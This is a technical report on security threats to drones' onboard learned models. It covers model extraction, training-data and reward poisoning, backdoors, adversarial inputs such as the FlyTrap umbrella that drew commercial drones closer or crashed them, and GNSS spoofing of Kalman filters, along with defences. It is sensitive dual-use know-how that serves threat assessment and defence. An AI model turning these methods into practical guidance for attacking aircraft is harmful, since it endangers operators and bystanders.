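# Model extraction and decision poisoning against onboard drone autonomy, and how they differ from adversarial input attacks

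## How a drone's onboard models are built, flown and updated

Autonomous drones carry trained models, usually neural networks, that turn sensor data into decisions about where to fly, what to follow and where to land. An adversary can attack these models in several ways. Model extraction means copying a model, or recovering its parameters, without the owner's permission. Decision poisoning means corrupting the data, rewards or feedback from which a model learns, which changes its later decisions. An adversarial input attack, or evasion, leaves the model unchanged and alters its inputs. A drone's exposure to each attack depends on which of its components are trained, where they run, and who handles them before and after each flight.

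This report uses "decision poisoning" as a convenient label for attacks that the literature names more narrowly. An attack is called data poisoning when the attacker corrupts training examples, reward poisoning when the attacker corrupts the score a model learns from, and a backdoor or Trojan attack when the model acquires hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger (a particular pattern, object or situation). Definitions vary between papers. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), which covers neurotechnology and not drones, reserves "data poisoning" for attacks that lower a model's overall performance and treats backdoors separately. In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a landing-pad classifier by poisoning its training images, so their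 attack could be called either data poisoning or a backdoor attack. They use "Trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably.

### The layers between camera and motor

*Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (Riss, Krátký and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with only one part produced by training. The drone flies around a transmission tower and photographs the insulators, the parts that hold live conductors away from the steel. It has no map of the tower and starts with little more than the tower's maximum height and width, its approximate GPS position and the positions of the neighbouring towers.

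Its sensors are a camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The perception model is YOLOv11n, a small model from a widely used family of object detectors, and it draws a box around each insulator in the camera image. Only this network is learned. Conventional code projects the laser points onto the image, keeps those inside the box, groups them into clusters, and fits a line through the nearest cluster to get the insulator's position and orientation. In a real flight, the best version of this procedure located insulators with a mean error of 0.16 metres, both horizontally and vertically. A state machine (a fixed set of modes with rules for switching between them) then selects the drone's next action. The drone follows an exploration path until it has located an insulator, then computes viewpoints, flies to them, takes pictures and returns to the path. A conventional planner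 generates each trajectory, and a further check compares it with a safety region around the tower.

The detector affects where the drone flies, even though it only outputs boxes around objects in images. A false box can send the drone to photograph the wrong thing, and a missed insulator leaves the inspection incomplete. The detector has less influence on whether the drone hits the tower, because the safety region is based on the tower's known dimensions, not on camera images.

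The flight controller sits below the planner. It keeps the aircraft stable and turns targets into motor speeds. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how this works in ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that runs on more than a million vehicles. A Kalman filter, which weighs each noisy sensor by its uncertainty, estimates where the drone is and how it is moving. Nested loops then correct the error, which is the difference between target and estimate. The position loop runs 50 times a second, the velocity loop 100 times, and the loops for attitude and rotation rate 400 times. Each applies a fixed formula to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. This level has no trained model for an attacker to copy or poison, although false sensor readings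 can mislead a Kalman filter too.

Other designs use learning at lower levels of the control stack. The part that maps what a drone senses, or its estimated state, to an action is usually called a policy. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *APG-Planner*, trained a policy that takes a depth image, the drone's own motion and the direction of the goal, and outputs nine numbers that set the position, velocity and acceleration at the end of the next stretch of trajectory. An ordinary flight controller then tracks that trajectory. Their real quadrotor reached 11 metres per second. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, flew a real quadrotor with a network that maps the drone's state directly to the thrust of its four rotors. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, flew a single policy of this kind on ten different real quadrotors weighing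 from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms.

Few drones in service use such policies. Eschmann and colleagues write that the classical cascade of controllers is still the most widely used, and version 1.18 of PX4, another open-source autopilot, includes their policy as a module that PX4's *RAPTOR* page labels experimental. Someone protecting a drone in 2026 should therefore expect it to have learned perception, sometimes a learned planner, and only rarely learned motor control.

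### What runs on board, and why

In the usual setup described in PX4's *Companion Computers*, the flight controller runs the core flight and safety code, and a separate companion computer, usually a small Linux machine, handles computationally heavy work such as collision prevention. A fast serial or Ethernet connection joins the two. Traffic to the ground station and the cloud usually goes through the companion computer as well, so the machine holding the large models is often also the one exposed to external traffic.

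Many drones use an Nvidia Jetson as their onboard computer. Ryan (2026), in *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones*, reports that Alphabet's delivery company Wing uses the Jetson Orin Nano Super across its fleet and will evaluate a successor with 8 gigabytes of memory, which Nvidia expects to release in the first half of 2027. The American manufacturer Skydio puts a Jetson Orin in its X10. *Project SCOUT* (2026), a research interceptor, pairs a Jetson Orin NX with a Pixhawk flight controller and flies without a ground computer. A drone may also carry many models at once. The chip maker Qualcomm (2021) counted nine deep neural networks on the Skydio 2.

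Time is one reason for keeping all this on the aircraft. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones, point out that a delivery drone among buildings must sense, plan and issue motor commands within milliseconds, and that small variations in delay can destabilise it. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software company Scaleout, reports that a small YOLO detector on a Jetson Orin Nano took about 30 milliseconds per image on a military drone that the company tested in the Swedish winter. At roughly 20 metres per second, the drone flies 0.6 metres in that time. It would fly 10 metres during a half-second round trip to a server.

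The other reason is jamming. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes how the most capable models need outside computing power, and therefore a link that an enemy can jam or exploit, while models small enough to run onboard are narrower. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will need at least one to three more years to fit on most drones. Running models locally also creates a risk for their owner, because every drone that might crash or be bought by a stranger contains a copy of the weights. GovAI says leading AI companies may refuse to let their models run locally in combat zones, partly because the weights could be stolen.

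### How the models learn

The insulator detector comes from supervised learning. People label a set of images, and training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label (the correct boxes), $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ measures the size of the mistake. The formula measures mistakes only against the labels, so anyone who changes the labels changes what the network is trained to output.

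Imitation learning has almost the same form, but the label is now the action $a_i$ that an expert took in state $s_i$, the state being a description of the drone's situation such as its position, speed and tilt:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \big\rVert^2$$

The expert may be a human pilot, a slow planner or another network. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 "teacher" policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one small student to imitate them all. Producing the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and the imitation took 1.9 hours. This difference is relevant to extraction because an outsider who copies a policy from its behaviour is also doing imitation learning, with the victim's drone as the teacher. But the outsider can't query the teacher at will, as the researchers could, so the 1.9 hours doesn't indicate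 how long such a copy would take.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward $r_t$ after each one. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

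The teachers in RAPTOR learned this way. At each step, their reward function starts from a bonus of 1.5 and subtracts the distance to the target in metres, a smaller penalty for facing the wrong way, and a penalty for abrupt changes in motor commands. It also subtracts 100 if the drone leaves its permitted range of position or speed. With the study's discount γ of 0.99, a drone that hovers steadily on its target approaches a return of 1.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 150, and one that hovers a metre away approaches 50. These terms alone define good flying for the policy, so someone who can alter them, or the values they produce, can redirect what it learns.

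Training produces a list of numbers, called parameters, and the length of that list varies widely between models. The policy of Hwangbo and colleagues has 18 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 4 outputs. Each unit has one weight per incoming value plus one bias, so the first layer has 18 × 64 + 64 = 1,216 parameters, the second has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 and the output layer has 64 × 4 + 4 = 260, for a total of 5,636. The landing-pad classifier of Ahmari and colleagues has about 2,700 times as many.

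| Model | Task | Parameters | Storage at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of Eschmann and colleagues | State to motor commands, many quadrotors | 2,084 | 8 kilobytes |
| Policy of Hwangbo and colleagues | State to rotor thrust, one quadrotor | 5,636 | 23 kilobytes |
| Earlier adaptive policy, as counted by Eschmann and colleagues | Rotation and thrust control | 114,872 | 459 kilobytes |
| Classifier of Ahmari and colleagues | Camera image to landing-pad decision | 15,241,025 | 61 megabytes |

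Most of the difference comes from the input. A flight policy receives a handful of numbers that other software has already cleaned up, while a vision model has to extract information from raw pixels. Size also affects where a model runs. The 2,084-parameter policy uses less than a tenth of the computing power of the smallest flight controller in the study, so a search for a drone's learned components has to cover the flight controller as well as the companion computer.

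### From the first photograph to the next update

Riss and colleagues gathered about 3,200 images over several real flights, split them at random into training and validation sets, and tested the detector on images from a different day. They also made about 1,500 images in a simulator and trained a separate set of parameters on those, because simulated insulators look too different from real ones. An outsider can first influence the model during data collection. Transmission towers stand in the open, so a stranger can change the scene before the camera arrives. If an operator buys images or pays another firm to label them, that supplier can alter the data more directly. During training, whoever runs the computers and maintains the software has access to the model.

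Many developers build on existing models. Ahmari and colleagues took VGG16, a network pretrained on the public ImageNet image collection, and replaced its top layer with their own layers. They trained the new layers first and then adjusted the last four layers of the old network, using images from more than 5,000 frames of their own flight video. VGG16 without its top has about 14.7 million parameters, so about 97% of the finished classifier's parameters originally came from the pretrained network. PX4's *Neural Network Control* also offers a pretrained control policy that needs no training for the owner's particular aircraft. Butler and colleagues warn that integrators increasingly assemble drones from black-box AI services whose failures they cannot reason about. A supplier of such parts can tamper with a model without going near the drone.

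The next step, loading the model onto the drone, often changes the file. For the inspection drone, Riss and colleagues converted the detector with TensorRT, an Nvidia tool that speeds up inference, and report a negligible effect on accuracy. The drone therefore flies with a different file from the one training produced, and a check on one does not automatically cover the other. Where the model is stored also varies. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues build the network into the firmware, so replacing it means reinstalling the firmware. The PX4 module for the RAPTOR policy instead reads the parameters from a memory card, and an operator can replace them over MAVLink, the messaging protocol between drones and ground stations. This is convenient for developers, but the model's security then depends partly on the link. As Konapalli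 and colleagues note, MAVLink has neither encryption nor authentication by default. PX4 1.18 adopts the standard form of message signing, which lets a drone verify who sent a command but does not hide the contents. It is also the first PX4 release to include a software bill of materials, an exact record of what the firmware contains. A policy on a memory card is outside the firmware, so its owner needs a separate record of it.

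People with no access to the drone can observe its model's behavior in flight. The inspection drone leaves its exploration path once it has located an insulator, so a bystander watching it learns something about what the detector found and when. The bystander can also put objects in front of the camera. Someone with physical possession of the drone can read its storage or measure its side channels, the information it leaks through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions.

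ArduPilot keeps structured flight logs, and PX4's documentation gives a configuration that logs the learned policy's inputs and the motor commands at the maximum rate. Investigators will want these logs after a crash, but the logs also contain pairs of states and actions, which are the data used in imitation learning. An owner who protects the model file but shares the logs freely therefore exposes much of the data needed to copy the model.

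The logs and images are then used to build the next version of the models. Scaleout describes a system that packages new models and pushes them to single drones or whole swarms without manual work. It also supports federated learning, in which each ground station trains on its own data and sends only model updates, which the system merges into a common model. An intruder at one ground station, or anyone who controls the update server, could thus influence drones they cannot access directly. Some designs also change the model's parameters during deployment, using data the drone has just collected (online learning). Butler and colleagues observe that certification lags behind, because it relies on fixed requirements and test suites while the models keep changing. Their recommendations include over-the-air updates that provably preserve drones' timing guarantees across a whole fleet, on a timescale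 of five to eight years.

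## Working out which attack a given aircraft is exposed to

Bystanders, suppliers and people in possession of the aircraft can each alter different things, so deciding which attacks apply to a drone starts with what each of them can reach. Writing the attacks as optimisation problems makes these differences exact.

### Three optimisation problems

In an adversarial input attack, the attacker looks for the change δ to the model's input x that causes the largest error:

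$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the training formula, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as anything that fits on a printed sheet. Training varies θ and holds the data fixed, and the attacker does the reverse. An attacker who knows θ can calculate which change to each pixel raises the error fastest. One who doesn't know θ has to find δ by trial and error, or calculate it on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

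In decision poisoning, the attacker chooses a set of bad examples P and leaves the owner to do the training:

$$\max_{P} \; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D\,\cup\, P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

D is the clean data, and A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. The second half is the owner's training problem, nested inside the attacker's problem (bilevel optimisation). The attacker has to predict how the bad examples will change the trained model, which can take a lot of computing. A cruder attacker can mislabel images instead. In reinforcement learning, P stands for altered rewards or experiences.

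Model extraction is a search for a second model, $g_\phi$, that behaves like the first:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, d\big(g_\phi(x),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

Here d measures the difference between the two outputs. If d is 0 when the decisions agree and 1 when they don't, the average is the rate of disagreement, and one minus that rate is the copy's fidelity. The search uses only the original model's outputs and changes nothing on the aircraft. Someone who reads the parameters out of the drone's storage can skip the search, since φ then equals θ.

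| | Adversarial input attack | Decision poisoning | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The scene or signal that the sensors pick up | Training data, labels, rewards or feedback, and through them the parameters | Nothing on the aircraft |
| When | In flight, after training | During data collection, training or a later update | In flight, or while an outsider holds the aircraft or its logs |
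| Access the attacker needs | A position within sight or radio range | A way into the data, a supplier's work or the update process | Flight behaviour to watch, logs, or the aircraft itself |
| Does the effect outlast the attacker's presence? | Not in the model, though crash damage does | Yes, until the owner retrains or replaces the model | The copy lasts, and the aircraft flies as before |
| How many aircraft | Those that meet the altered scene or signal | Every aircraft that loads the model | One is enough to copy a model that a whole fleet shares |
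| What the operator can notice | Odd behaviour in one place, and perhaps the object in recorded images | Worse test results, or nothing until a trigger appears | Often nothing, unless an aircraft goes missing |
| What repairs it | Removing the object, adding an independent sensor, or making the model more robust | Removing the bad data and retraining, or returning to a clean version | Nothing recalls the copy, but a new model makes it less useful |

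An operator who mistakes one attack for another will probably choose the wrong repair. Removing an object from a landing site does not remove a backdoor that the same kind of object can trigger elsewhere, and retraining on data that still contains the poisoned examples is likely to reproduce the fault.

### The NIST taxonomy, and where drones fit badly

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unusable (an availability breakdown), make it produce the outputs the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or obtain restricted information from it (a privacy compromise).

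Input attacks, which the taxonomy lists as evasion, violate integrity at the deployment stage. Poisoning happens at the training stage and can violate either availability or integrity. Extraction compromises the privacy of a deployed model, though security engineers would more often call this a loss of confidentiality. The taxonomy has a separate class, model poisoning, for attacks in which the attacker controls the parameters directly, such as swapping the policy file on a drone's memory card. The result resembles decision poisoning, but the owner can repair it more quickly by reloading a verified file, without retraining.

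Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is whether the attacker can also choose the labels of the poisoned examples. The list omits physical possession of the machine, and the account of extraction mostly concerns cloud-hosted models that customers can query. A bystander has no such access to a drone in flight and sees only what it does, but someone who has bought the same type of drone may be able to show it thousands of images. When the taxonomy is applied to drones, possession of the aircraft should therefore be recorded as a separate capability.

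Some attacks don't fit neatly into any one column of the table. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which count as attacks on availability and require only the ability to send inputs to a model. On a drone that must react within milliseconds, an input that slowed the model down could do harm even if every answer were correct. Their taxonomy leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity, so an assessment based on it alone would miss an intruder who disables the companion computer.

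Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide attacks on self-driving cars in a similar way. They treat data, model and input as separate targets, and list side-channel attacks and interference with communications separately from extraction and evasion. Readers citing NIST's attack identifiers may need to know that the official page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has a June 2025 notice of an error on page x, which contains part of the identifier index.

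The taxonomy's last dimension is how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query the model. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The attacker's level of knowledge has a large effect on results, as an attack on real drones shows.

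### FlyTrap: an input attack on drones that follow people

Many consumer drones can follow a person at a steady distance. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) found in *FlyTrap* that a printed umbrella can make such a drone fly towards the person instead. They presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

The user selects a target on the screen, and the drone stores the image of it as a template. For each new frame, a neural network called a tracker finds the target and draws a box around it. A separate controller turns the drone to keep the box in the centre. It uses the size of the box as a measure of distance, and moves the drone forward or back to keep that size constant.

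A simple camera model explains the flaw. A person of height H at distance d appears in the image with a height proportional to H/d. If the drone started at distance $d_0$, the controller tries to hold the apparent height at its original value, proportional to $H/d_0$. Now suppose that the tracker reports only a fraction s of the true height. The drone stops moving when

$$\frac{sH}{d} = \frac{H}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = s\,d_0$$

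If s stays constant, the drone stops short of the target. With s at 0.4, for example, a drone that began 12 metres away would settle at 4.8 metres. If s keeps falling as the drone approaches, the drone keeps coming. Xie and colleagues built both versions of the attack. The controller works as designed throughout, and only the box is wrong.

The study first assumes that the attacker knows the tracking model completely (a white-box attack), and suggests that an attacker could get this knowledge by buying the same drone and reverse engineering it. The researchers did not do this to a commercial drone. They ran their white-box tests on four published trackers, so the study assumes extraction rather than demonstrating it.

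On recorded video, a frame counted as a success when the box had shrunk onto part of the umbrella and the tracker was still confident. Scores were averaged over a range of strict and loose thresholds. The progressive attack averaged 53.6% across the four trackers, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella carrying a plain photograph of the target. When both the person and the place were new, the attack's score dropped to 34.0%, compared with 12.6% for the photograph.

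The score fell sharply when the researchers tried a pattern on a tracker it was not designed for. The progressive version then averaged 4.0%. The simpler version averaged 13.1%, and its best pattern averaged 18.2%. Knowing the exact model therefore helped the attacker a great deal in these tests.

The physical white-box test used a Holybro X500 quadcopter running one of the known trackers. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the box had returned to its original size. The progressive attack brought the drone within half a metre in every run with both trackers it was tested on, and no run without the progressive design got that close. The study also reports complete success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs started inside that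 range, so the half-metre result is more informative. Carrying the drone by hand also leaves out the effects of wind, momentum and the flight controller's limits.

The commercial tests were real flights, and the researchers had no knowledge of the drones' software. They flew each of three models ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 metres | Came within 6 metres | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
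| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Already inside | Already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Already inside | Already inside | 80% |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83% (95% confidence interval). Only one of the umbrellas deceived all three drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks on the state of the tracker that the Mini 4 Pro has. They reported the flaw to both manufacturers before publishing. The flights still show that an attacker can bring down some consumer drones without a copy of the model. Keeping the model secret therefore doesn't remove the weakness, though it makes a tailored attack harder.

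The researchers also tested three published defences, which look for inconsistencies over time or between models. PercepGuard checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian would. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of the ordinary attacks, but only 2.8% of those adjusted to avoid it. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and with the target's body pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% after a similar adjustment. It also raised an alarm for 66.3% of cases with a harmless umbrella, which would make it hard to use in the rain. The adjustments reduced the attack's effectiveness only slightly. VisionGuard compares the drone's motion with a prediction, and in a simulator it missed the attack at every setting the researchers tried.

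According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing attacks specifically against them, including 13 defences in one study. They consider adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising approaches. Adversarial training adds attacked examples with correct labels to the training data, randomized smoothing takes the network's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input, and formal verification proves properties of the network. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing reduce accuracy, and formal verification is too slow for large models. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence made for trackers, since most such work concerns misclassified images.

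A drone that measured distance separately, for example with a stereo camera, would not have to rely on the size of the box. That would address the flaw in the control loop but would not make the tracker more robust. It would also be only a partial fix, because an attacker can deceive stereo cameras too. The 6-metre threshold in the study is the working range of one such attack.

### Attacks that combine

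A backdoor attack requires both poisoning and a later input that contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and deployment inputs. The attacker can alter the training code instead of the training data, which matters when an owner hires another company to train the model. Removing one trigger object leaves the backdoor in the model, so a defender needs to repair the poisoning.

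After an incident, a backdoor and an input attack can look identical, because in both cases an object appeared and the drone made a bad decision. An investigator might show the same object to a second model, trained on trusted data, and suspect a backdoor if only the first model fails. But an input attack can also affect only the first model. Most of FlyTrap's progressive patterns did not work on trackers other than their intended one, even though nobody had poisoned anything. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

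Extraction is often a step toward an input attack. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate δ in private, test it as often as necessary and approach the real drone only once. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers without a copy can now fool image classifiers with fewer than about 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service, but it is impractical against a stranger's drone overhead, where each query would mean showing the aircraft another object. With a copy, or a purchased drone of the same type, the attacker can run these tests without the target aircraft. The attacker can also use the copy to help design poisoned examples, by training it on them and watching the result.

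The order can also be reversed. Xie and colleagues drew a Mini 4 Pro closer and shot it down with a net gun, and they point out that whoever captures a drone can reverse engineer it. An attack that leaves the model unchanged can therefore give the attacker the aircraft that carries it.

Online learning removes the boundary between input attacks and poisoning. Suppose that a drone updates its parameters after each observation, with a step size η:

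$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t + \delta),\, y_t\big)$$

The change δ affects both the decision at time t and the update, so part of its effect remains in $\theta_{t+1}$ and in later learning after the attacker leaves. A practical test is to return the drone to an unaltered scene. If it behaves normally, the attack was probably on the input alone, although a drone with a backdoor would also behave normally there. If the fault persists, the parameters may have changed.

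The real-world poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved systems that kept learning. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. None of these systems was a robot, but as with a learning drone, strangers supplied some of their training data in ordinary use.

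### A "backdoor" that leaves the models alone

The name of an attack can be misleading. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SSD*, describe a "state-based stealthy backdoor attack" on drone route planning that feeds false satellite-navigation data to the drone's Kalman filter. Despite its name, the attack isn't poisoning, because it doesn't alter a trained model or anything a model learns from.

The filter receives a measurement $z_k$ at each step and uses it to correct its prediction. In the attack, the measurement becomes

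$$z_k = h(\hat{X}_k) + \delta_k + v_k$$

where h gives the measurement that the filter expects in its estimated state $\hat{X}_k$, $v_k$ is ordinary noise and $\delta_k$ is the false part. The filter then moves its estimate by $K_k\delta_k$, where the gain $K_k$ is the weight it gives to new measurements. As in an input attack, the algorithm stays fixed and the input changes. The "trigger" is the drone's own motion: the attacker uses one kind of falsification in straight flight and another during manoeuvres, when the filter's predictions are less reliable. Wang and colleagues say that backdoors in neural networks inspired this design.

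They tested it in simulation with the PX4 autopilot's navigation software. The average position error rose from 0.95 to 5.68 metres on a straight path, and the error at the end of a U-shaped route rose from 0.95 to 10.47 metres. A standard statistical check flagged at most 5% of the measurements on any of the three routes. The simulator's noise closely matched recordings from a real receiver, but the researchers did not spoof a flying drone. They acknowledge that the attacker must follow the victim's movements closely, and they estimate a more than 73% chance that a common camera-based tracker loses its target after 60 seconds.

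Wang and colleagues propose two ways to deliver the false data. In the first, the attacker flies another drone alongside and transmits false signals. This is navigation spoofing, which matches input attacks in every row of the table except that the deceived component is not a trained model. In the second, a supplier plants malicious software that watches the drone's motion and falsifies its position from within. Like a neural backdoor, this software would persist after the attacker left, but it is a conventional software implant. Inspecting training data would not reveal either attack. The relevant protections are signal authentication, independent position sensors and checks on the drone's software. The researchers also suggest adjusting the filter's noise settings in flight, which can make it less sensitive to false signals but also somewhat less accurate.

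### How little of this evidence comes from the field

Most of the studies behind the table took place in laboratories or simulators. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a research programme on attacks against military AI for this reason. Its *SABER* page describes poisoning, adversarial patches and model stealing as theoretical risks that nobody has demonstrated in operational settings, and concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations the researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings.

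FlyTrap has since weakened part of that description, because it tested commercial drones outdoors without the researchers having seen their software. But these flights were planned experiments with consumer drones, a fixed starting distance and no opponent trying to keep the aircraft safe. They also provide no evidence about poisoning or extraction in the field.

SABER responds by building a red team, a group that plays the attacker with the owner's permission, to test autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also accepts tampering with the software environment in which a model runs as a valid attack. It limits the programme to discriminative AI, which classifies or detects, rather than language models. In SIGNAL Media's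 *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that earlier work concentrated too much on the model, and names the sensors, data pipelines and communication links as other weak points.

The plan that Bastian describes has four months of preparation and nine months of exercises with ground vehicles before the drone exercises begin. Proposals were due in May 2025, so even if work had started on the day of the deadline, the drone exercises could not have begun before June 2026.

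Real attacks on other kinds of AI suggest that a drone's attackers may also use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 pages designed to evade the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by solving an optimisation problem. A drone's owner should test the drone against such crude changes to a scene as well as against optimised patterns.

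### Two aircraft

A hypothetical delivery drone uses a camera model to judge whether a landing spot is clear. The model's parameters don't change between releases, and every drone in the fleet carries the same version. A second drone follows people and updates its tracker's parameters in flight.

| | Delivery drone with a frozen model | Tracking drone that learns in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Who can mount an input attack | Anyone at a delivery address or near the route | The person it follows, or someone close by |
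| Who can poison it | Suppliers of images, labels or pretrained parts, and anyone who controls training or updates | The same people, and also anyone its camera sees while it learns |
| How far poisoning spreads | To the whole fleet with the next release | To one aircraft, unless it shares what it learned |
| What a captured drone gives away | The model that the whole fleet uses, until the next release | The factory model and what this aircraft has learned since |
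| What suggests an input attack | Failures at one address | A fault that ends when the object leaves |
| What suggests poisoning | Failures at many addresses after an update | A fault that continues in ordinary scenes |
| First repair | Avoid the address, or return the fleet to the previous release | Discard the updates from that flight and restore a trusted version |

Freezing the delivery drone's model stops it from learning anything harmful during a flight, but any backdoor already present when the owner froze it will remain through every delivery. Checking therefore matters most when a new version is released, since one bad file reaches every aircraft. Input attacks are easier to mount, because customers know where and roughly when the drone will arrive, but each affects only the drones that come to that place. The delivery drone also depends on satellite navigation to find the address,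 so its owner has to consider spoofing of the kind Wang and colleagues simulated, whatever the state of its trained models.

A stranger with an umbrella may be both an input attacker and a poisoner of the tracking drone. The trackers in the FlyTrap study compare each frame with a template of the target. A tracker that also updated its parameters could learn to treat a small patch of the umbrella as the person, and might keep doing so after the umbrella was closed. The attacker would not need access to the manufacturer's data. The severity of the attack depends largely on what the drone does with its updates after landing. If it discards them, the attacker has to start again on the next flight. If it keeps them, the effect can last as long as that version of the model is in use. If it sends them to a shared server, the attack can also reach drones that never encountered the umbrella.

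## Estimating what an observer can copy from flight behaviour

Anyone who watches a drone fly sees a situation, such as a person walking away from it, and then the drone's response, such as accelerating forward. With enough of these pairs, the observer can train a model to copy the drone's behaviour. To judge how good that copy could be, the drone's owner has to estimate what the observer can see, what the observer already knows about the drone, and which situations never come up while the observer is watching.

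### Recorded flights as training data

Training a copy on recorded states and actions is imitation learning, with the victim's drone as the expert. The attacker wants the copy to match the original in every situation that matters, but training measures the copy's mistakes only in states the drone happened to visit. In other states, the copy's behaviour depends on how the attacker's network generalises.

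Flight logs can supply both the input and the action in each pair. An observer on the ground with a camera gets only positions and has to estimate the rest. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, estimate a ground robot's velocity and acceleration from three consecutive positions. If a drone is at 0, 1 and 2.05 metres at intervals of a tenth of a second, its speed has risen from 10 to 10.5 metres per second, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A one-centimetre error in the middle position would change that estimate by 2 metres per second squared. Longer intervals reduce the effect of such errors but blur quick manoeuvres. The acceleration is also only an indirect measure of the policy's action, because it depends on the flight controller, the motors and the wind as well.

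### Accuracy and fidelity

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, put two limits on a successful copy of a reinforcement-learning policy. In their notation, $a_i^*$ is the original's action at step i, $a_i$ is the copy's, r is the reward, and d is a distance between the two policies' action probabilities:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i^*) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i)\right| \le \delta \qquad \text{(accuracy)}$$

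$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\{a_1^*,\dots,a_T^*\},\{a_1,\dots,a_T\}\big)\big] \le \xi \qquad \text{(fidelity)}$$

In accuracy extraction, the copy must earn about as much reward as the original, while in fidelity extraction it must choose the same actions, including the wrong ones. A manufacturer that wanted to sell a rival product would need accuracy. An attacker would usually care more about fidelity, since a copy that landed more safely than the original would lack the mistakes the attacker was looking for.

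The attacker in this work can run the victim's policy in its normal environment and see each state and the chosen action, but doesn't know the network's structure, its parameters, the training algorithm or the policy's confidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of an adversary who deploys a robot and watches its reactions. For a drone, this attacker is more like a customer with access to the logs than a bystander.

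### Is extraction the same problem as imitation learning?

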